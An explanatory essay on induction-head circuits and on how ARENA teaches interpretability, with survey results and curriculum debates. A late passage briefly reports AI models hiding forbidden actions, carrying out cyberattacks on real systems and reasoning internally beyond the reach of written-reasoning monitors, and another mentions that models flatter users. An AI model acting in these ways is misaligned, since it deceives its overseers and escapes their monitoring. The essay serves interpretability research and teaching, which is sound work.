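Elhage and colleagues applied this kind of weight analysis to one-layer and two-layer attention-only models. They measured copying using the eigenvalues of each head's full OV circuit, and classified 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model as copying heads. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits, and a random matrix would have as many negative eigenvalues as positive. They call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own logits.

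The largest entries included many skip-trigrams. For instance, if "Israel" appeared earlier, the token "K" makes "nes", the next piece of "Knesset", more likely. Some heads did something close to induction for names that split into two tokens when they have no leading space. At "R", they attended back to " Ralph" and predicted "alph".

The weights also explained errors such as "keep … in bay". A model can avoid them by handling "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" in different heads. Elhage and colleagues often found such errors but did not measure how much they increased the loss.

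In the two-layer model, the only composition measured above the random level was K-composition between one layer-0 head and several layer-1 heads. The layer-0 head attended mainly to the previous token. The layer-1 heads were induction heads, which continued random sequences repeated three times. Their matching and copying matrices both had strongly positive eigenvalues. Choosing these heads partly for their high K-composition did not make the test circular, because the score is computed from norms, which have no sign, and so gave no reason to expect positive eigenvalues.

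They also checked whether V-composition mattered in total, even if each pair of heads contributed little. They saved the attention patterns, then reran the model with those patterns fixed and saved head outputs swapped in. This let them remove paths through more than a chosen number of heads. Paths through two heads in sequence had only a small effect on the loss.

A bug in the library had made the model look simpler than it was. The library swapped the order of matrices when it calculated composition scores, a shortcut that works for eigenvalues but not for norms. In the small example above, AC and CA both have only zero eigenvalues, but AC is zero while CA has norm 1. The corrected diagram kept the strong link to the previous-token head. It also showed that two of the induction heads drew on another layer-0 head, which attended to the last several tokens.

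### How much the simple account explains

Redwood Research tested the standard account with causal scrubbing. In this method, researchers state which paths through a model matter for a behaviour, then feed every other path activations from a different text. If the account is right, the loss should hardly change.

The test used an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. Like ARENA's practice model, it kept position vectors out of the values, but unlike that model, it had layer normalisation. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 did induction, and 0.0 was the main previous-token head. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which induction tends to help. The loss was 0.160 normally and 0.213 when the two induction heads received a different text. An explanation scores 100% if it recovers the whole gap of 0.053.

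In the simple account, the queries and values come only from token embeddings, and the keys come only from the previous-token head. Each later row of the table refines the one above.

| Account | Queries | Keys | Values | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Includes every layer-0 head's typical attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
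| Queries and keys also use the token two back | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treats three heads that attend to copies of the current token as reading that token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Allows for places where the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

With the simple account, the loss was still about 0.194. The queries were the weakest part. Several layer-0 heads attend to the current token or to earlier copies of it, which changes its representation in a predictable way, and the induction heads use the changed version. The induction heads also respond to matches longer than one token. The previous-token head did not always attend to the token immediately before. In "I've", where the apostrophe was split into two tokens, it attended from "ve" back to "I".

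Wrong data can actively hurt performance, so the scale behind the 35% can go below zero and isn't a true fraction. The 35% therefore doesn't mean that 65% of the heads' work is something other than induction. It also isn't comparable with Scherlis's 65%, because Scherlis replaced attention patterns with ideal ones, while causal scrubbing corrupts every path the account leaves out.

One of the framework paper's authors replied that the refinements were not a surprise, since the paper had called the previous-token circuit the "minimal way to create an induction head" and had also described matching on longer stretches. The author accepted that the team had misunderstood its own two-layer model because of the bug, but still thought, from informally looking at many examples, that most induction heads mainly do induction. The reply is fair to the paper, but most learners meet the minimal circuit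 first, and in Redwood's test that circuit left most of the gap in loss unexplained.

### Reading attention in larger models

In a large model, the residual stream at a position contains much more than a token and a label, so tables of token pairs miss a great deal. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, split attention scores by feature instead. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that stands for something recognisable, such as "name of an aunt or uncle". The researchers find features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active directions. The attention score before softmax then becomes a sum over pairs:

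```
score = Σ_a Σ_b  α_a β_b (f_a W_QK f_bᵀ)  +  bias and error terms
```

Feature a is active with strength α_a at the destination, and feature b is active with strength β_b at the source. The researchers call the terms QK attributions. The algebra is the same as in the practice model, except that features replace token embeddings.

In one test, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally" after the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The heads responsible favoured names, especially those of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the aunt-or-uncle feature at "Sally" from these heads' keys, the model predicted other typical aunts' names. To get this result, they had to change roughly 3–10% of all heads, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the others, which suggests that other heads normally compensate.

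With "Aunt Mary Sue … Aunt Mary", the standard induction match also appeared, between a "Mary" feature at the destination and a "token after Mary" feature at the source. The aunt-or-uncle features matched each other separately. QK attributions explain each attention score but not the competition between positions in the softmax, so researchers still have to search by hand for the reasons a head did not attend elsewhere.

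*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining one head across many texts. One induction head in the same Claude model matched words by sound. At "gleam", it attended to the line break after "dream", which ended an earlier line and has the same vowel. Its OV circuit then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would. A score based on exact token matches would miss this behaviour because "gleam" and "dream" are different tokens.

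Other heads were harder to label. One early head did at least three things: it linked the two pieces of a year (such as 1776, split into 1 and 776), linked the pieces of long words, and attended from one line break to an earlier one. With years, it unexpectedly attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986.

HeadVis also revealed K-composition that wasn't apparent from the tokens alone. In a text about a trip to Zambia, a head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to an unrelated "a". An earlier head had copied Zambia features to that "a" from the name of a Zambian charity, and the later head tends to link a place with something that doesn't belong with it. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

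## What the exercises do for people entering interpretability research

Participants in London reach set 1.2 early in a crowded week. ARENA lists eleven topics for the eighth run's week on transformers and interpretability (June 1 to 5, 2026), including TransformerLens and induction heads.

Each day starts with a lecture. Participants then work through the exercises in pairs and can call a teaching assistant over Slack if they get stuck. Each evening they fill in a two-minute form, and an algorithm uses their feedback on the pairing to find them partners they work well with. Participants in the eighth run disagreed about pair programming more than about anything else, though many thought it was the best way to learn this material. About ten of the 26 criticised the lectures, mostly for being rushed, and about as many praised them. ARENA counts the start of the interpretability week among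 its most demanding content. It is considering extra help on demanding days, such as bookable sessions with teaching assistants.

### Learning outside London

After its sixth run, in autumn 2025, ARENA decided that its limited resources would do more good helping people who study elsewhere than making small improvements to the London course. It has since moved the exercises to a new website. The old pages are still online, but ARENA no longer updates them, so a learner who follows an old link may find outdated material.

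Zhang (2026), in *My Experience Self-Studying The ARENA Program*, rated studying alone 9 out of 10 for usefulness and enjoyment, but complained that the order of the sections was sometimes confusing and that working alone could be isolating. This is one account by a software engineer who had encountered machine learning during a master's degree, and people who give up on the program are less likely to write about it.

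Other organisations also teach from the exercises. AI Safety Montréal's *AI Safety Technical Fundamentals* is a free, in-person course on 14 Saturdays between November 2026 and March 2027, with an instructor and up to 12 people per session. The organisation says the course uses ARENA's materials but is not an ARENA programme. Participants choose their sections with the instructor, so some may not do set 1.2. They pay a $300 deposit, which they get back when they complete their plan.

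The Montréal course takes its guide to the materials from the curriculum of the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA), a part-time programme that also lasts 14 weeks. TARA's *Widening AI Safety's Talent Pipeline* explains that many skilled people cannot leave a job or family for months to attend a full-time course abroad.

### Before and after the course

ARENA asks participants to rate their skills from 1 (complete beginner) to 10 (complete expert) before the first day and again on the last day. The table gives the average ratings for the programme's sixth, seventh and eighth runs (ARENA 6.0, 7.0 and 8.0).

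| | 6.0 (Sept–Oct 2025) | 7.0 (Jan–Feb 2026) | 8.0 (May–June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 27 | 29 | 26 |
| Confidence in identifying circuits | 4.2 → 7.9 | 4.2 → 8.7 | 4.3 → 7.9 |
| Confidence in mechanistic interpretability | 3.7 → 6.1 | 3.7 → 7.0 | 3.7 → 6.3 |
| Chose interpretability as their favourite part | 8 | 15 | 9 |
| Estimated time to learn the week's content alone | 3.5 weeks | 3.2 weeks | 2.4 weeks |

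The large rise in confidence recurred in three separate groups. It's harder to say how much skill improved, because the surveys didn't test it. ARENA could give participants an unfamiliar small model on the first and last days and see whether they can find its induction heads.

Participants in the sixth run pointed out another problem with self-ratings. As they learned more, they realised they had known less at the start than they thought, so their first ratings had been too high and the measured gain was too small. ARENA then began asking people at the end how accurate their first ratings had been. In the seventh run, roughly equal numbers thought they had rated themselves too high, too low and about right. In the eighth, most thought they had been about right, but a significant minority said they had rated themselves too low, which would make the gain look too big.

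There is also no comparison group. Participants might have made some of the same gains by working through the notebooks at home for five weeks, or by taking any good course on the subject. ARENA received 571 applications for its eighth run and accepted about 30 people, so it could survey applicants who narrowly missed a place to see what they had learned by the same date.

None of these figures measures the effect of set 1.2 alone. The same week includes an exercise on the circuit that GPT-2 Small uses to complete sentences like the earlier one about John and Mary, which presumably also affects confidence in identifying circuits. The final survey came three weeks after the interpretability week ended, when some people had used the methods again in their own projects. The gain in interpretability also doesn't stand out from the rest of the course. In the eighth run, confidence in identifying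 circuits rose by 3.6 points, compared with 4.6 and 4.7 for building two kinds of reinforcement-learning agent.

The drop from 8.7 to 7.9 between the seventh and eighth runs means little. The seventh group rated nearly everything higher, including the office, while the eighth had a 40-minute commute and slept without air conditioning through several heatwaves.

The estimates of time saved are participants' guesses about how long they would have taken to reach the same proficiency alone, which they had not tried. Some people in the eighth run also reported that they and others got through only about half of the intended material that week, so 2.4 weeks may be the time needed for much less than the full set of exercises. That could explain part of the fall from 3.2 weeks, as could better AI tutors or a group with more doctoral students, but ARENA does not give a reason.

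One participant said that ARENA gave them the structure and motivation to study the material at all, but did not teach it much faster than self-study would have. Saving time may therefore not be the main benefit. The deposit in Montréal also addresses the problem of motivation.

### Careers

Six of the 26 people in ARENA's eighth run had full-time AI safety jobs due to start within four months, but all six had their offers before the course began. Another six were in hiring processes, two of which ARENA attributes to the time in London. It also attributes one hiring process to the seventh run. ARENA says that one person in the sixth run found a part-time role through the programme, and that at least two others were in hiring processes that had started because of it.

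Across the three runs, that makes one part-time role and at least five hiring processes among 82 people. These numbers probably understate the effect, because the surveys took place on the last day and hiring often takes months. In its call for applicants to the ninth run, ARENA says that former participants have joined research fellowships such as MATS, worked at organisations including Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute, and founded their own organisations, but it doesn't say how many. Numbers would still be hard to interpret, because ARENA selects people partly for how likely they are to go into AI safety. Eight of the 26 participants in the eighth run came from AI safety work or fellowships.

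A follow-up after a year would tell us more, especially if it included unsuccessful applicants.

### How much reverse engineering to teach

One participant in the eighth run asked whether ARENA should spend less time on mechanistic interpretability, given the industry's changing priorities. Nine months earlier, some participants had wanted more time on it and suggested two weeks.

The priorities have changed. In December 2025, Nanda, McDougall, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering. It would choose problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well and measure its progress empirically. A year later, Lindsey (2026) described a similar move by Anthropic's team in *Interpretability team priorities update*. That team had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms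 of neural networks, and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Neither team is giving up on interpretability, however, and Lindsey's reasons support doing more of it. Anthropic found that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If models do more of their thinking internally, people who monitor only the written reasoning will miss more, and methods that inspect activations will become more important. Lindsey also mentions investigations of misbehaviour, including cyberattacks on real systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions, where investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted. The participant is therefore asking both how much time to give interpretability and how much of that time to spend on reverse engineering, and the announcements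 bear mostly on the second question.

ARENA has already changed the mix. Between the seventh and eighth runs it added material on three methods:

- Linear probes are simple classifiers that learn to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations.
- Activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions in ordinary language about another model's activations.
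- Attribution graphs map which internal features influenced one another, and the output, on a particular prompt.

It also added a chapter on alignment science by McDougall, ARENA's founder, with exercises on topics such as interpreting models that reason at length before answering. Participants liked the additions, but the interpretability week is still five days long. Some people already get through only half of the material, so each new topic takes time from an older one.

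Neel Nanda, who created TransformerLens, supports ARENA but criticises the research programme that set 1.2 comes from. In a guide for newcomers last updated in September 2025, he recommends ARENA's exercises for learning to code a transformer and run experiments. He advises spending at most a month, or about 200 working hours, on the basics, and then learning by doing research, beginning with throwaway projects of one to five days each.

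Nanda counts linear probes, sparse autoencoders and activation patching among the essential techniques. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a model into another to see how the output changes. Nanda rates direct logit attribution as only "nice-to-have", and considers it "basically doomed" to try to reverse-engineer a model completely into a form people can understand. Models seem to have some high-level structure that drives their important behaviour, along with a very long tail of increasingly obscure rules of thumb. Researchers can often ignore the tail for practical purposes, but not if they want guarantees about what a model will do.

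When Redwood Research tested the induction circuit, the simple account of it needed several refinements, even in a two-layer model. A large model contains many more mechanisms, most of which nobody has identified, and there is little reason to expect simple accounts to fit them any better.

Some researchers are more optimistic. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) discusses two posts in which Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that individual neurons are easier to interpret than researchers had assumed. In one experiment, Goodfire removed the weakest 92% of neuron activations, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. This is encouraging, particularly because it concerns MLP neurons, which the practice model leaves out. But researchers still have to explain the neurons that remain active, and testingthewaters notes that nobody outside the leading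 labs knows whether the result applies to those labs' unpublished architectures.

### Why teach a worked circuit

Even if Nanda is right about large models, there is a good case for keeping set 1.2, because it gives learners a problem whose answer they can check. When a probe or an activation oracle flags a large model as deceptive, there may be no independent way to check the result. In the practice model, learners can compare attention patterns, ablations and weights, and see where one method gives a misleading result. For example, direct logit attribution gives a low score to the previous-token head, one of the two heads in the circuit, but the induction stripe fades when learners remove that head. Learners who have seen a standard method fail this way are more likely to ask what it misses elsewhere.

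Much of the practical skill also applies to other interpretability methods. Activation patching uses a hook that replaces an activation with one from a cached run. Steering, which pushes a model towards some behaviour, uses a hook that adds a vector to the residual stream. People usually train probes on cached activations. Learners who know what the residual stream is and how to read and change it need to learn little new code for any of these.

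This case is strongest for the notebook's first three parts. The fourth, on reading the circuit from the weights, requires the most mathematics and is the hardest to apply to a model with MLPs and many layers. It also lets learners check the circuit across the whole vocabulary, which experiments on sample texts cannot do. But a learner with only a day would probably do better to spend the last few hours on patching. The core session in arena-in-12-weeks stops even earlier, before hooks, which learners need for almost everything that follows.

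### AI coding help

In exercises of this kind, learners fill in missing functions until the tests pass. A coding assistant can now complete most of these exercises whether or not the learner understands the material, so finishing the notebook is weaker evidence of skill than it was a few years ago.

Nanda nevertheless thinks it is a mistake not to make language models a core part of coding, and partly credits better models for a marked improvement in the researchers Nanda supervises. Nanda thinks newcomers can use plenty of AI help with the code as long as they can correctly explain the core of each technique. The guide suggests writing out an explanation and asking a model to criticise it as if someone else had written it, since models tend to flatter the user. Nanda also passes on a former student's advice to have a model write new exercises, with empty functions and tests. Zhang began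 studying interpretability with an AI tutor, and agentic coding was among the additions that ARENA's eighth group requested most often.

Learners who use a coding assistant could spend the time they save on typing on the parts of set 1.2 that tests don't cover. They can write down which cells of an attention pattern should be bright before they plot it, or choose the control head for an ablation and say what result would count against their explanation. They still have to check the code, because some mistakes, such as zeroing the wrong axis, raise no error. An assistant can make that mistake as easily as a person can, and a learner who doesn't know what the axes mean won't notice it.

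AI Safety Montréal expects its participants to be able to pass the tests without copying the solution, and to explain a concept in five minutes, with an example, to someone working on a different section.
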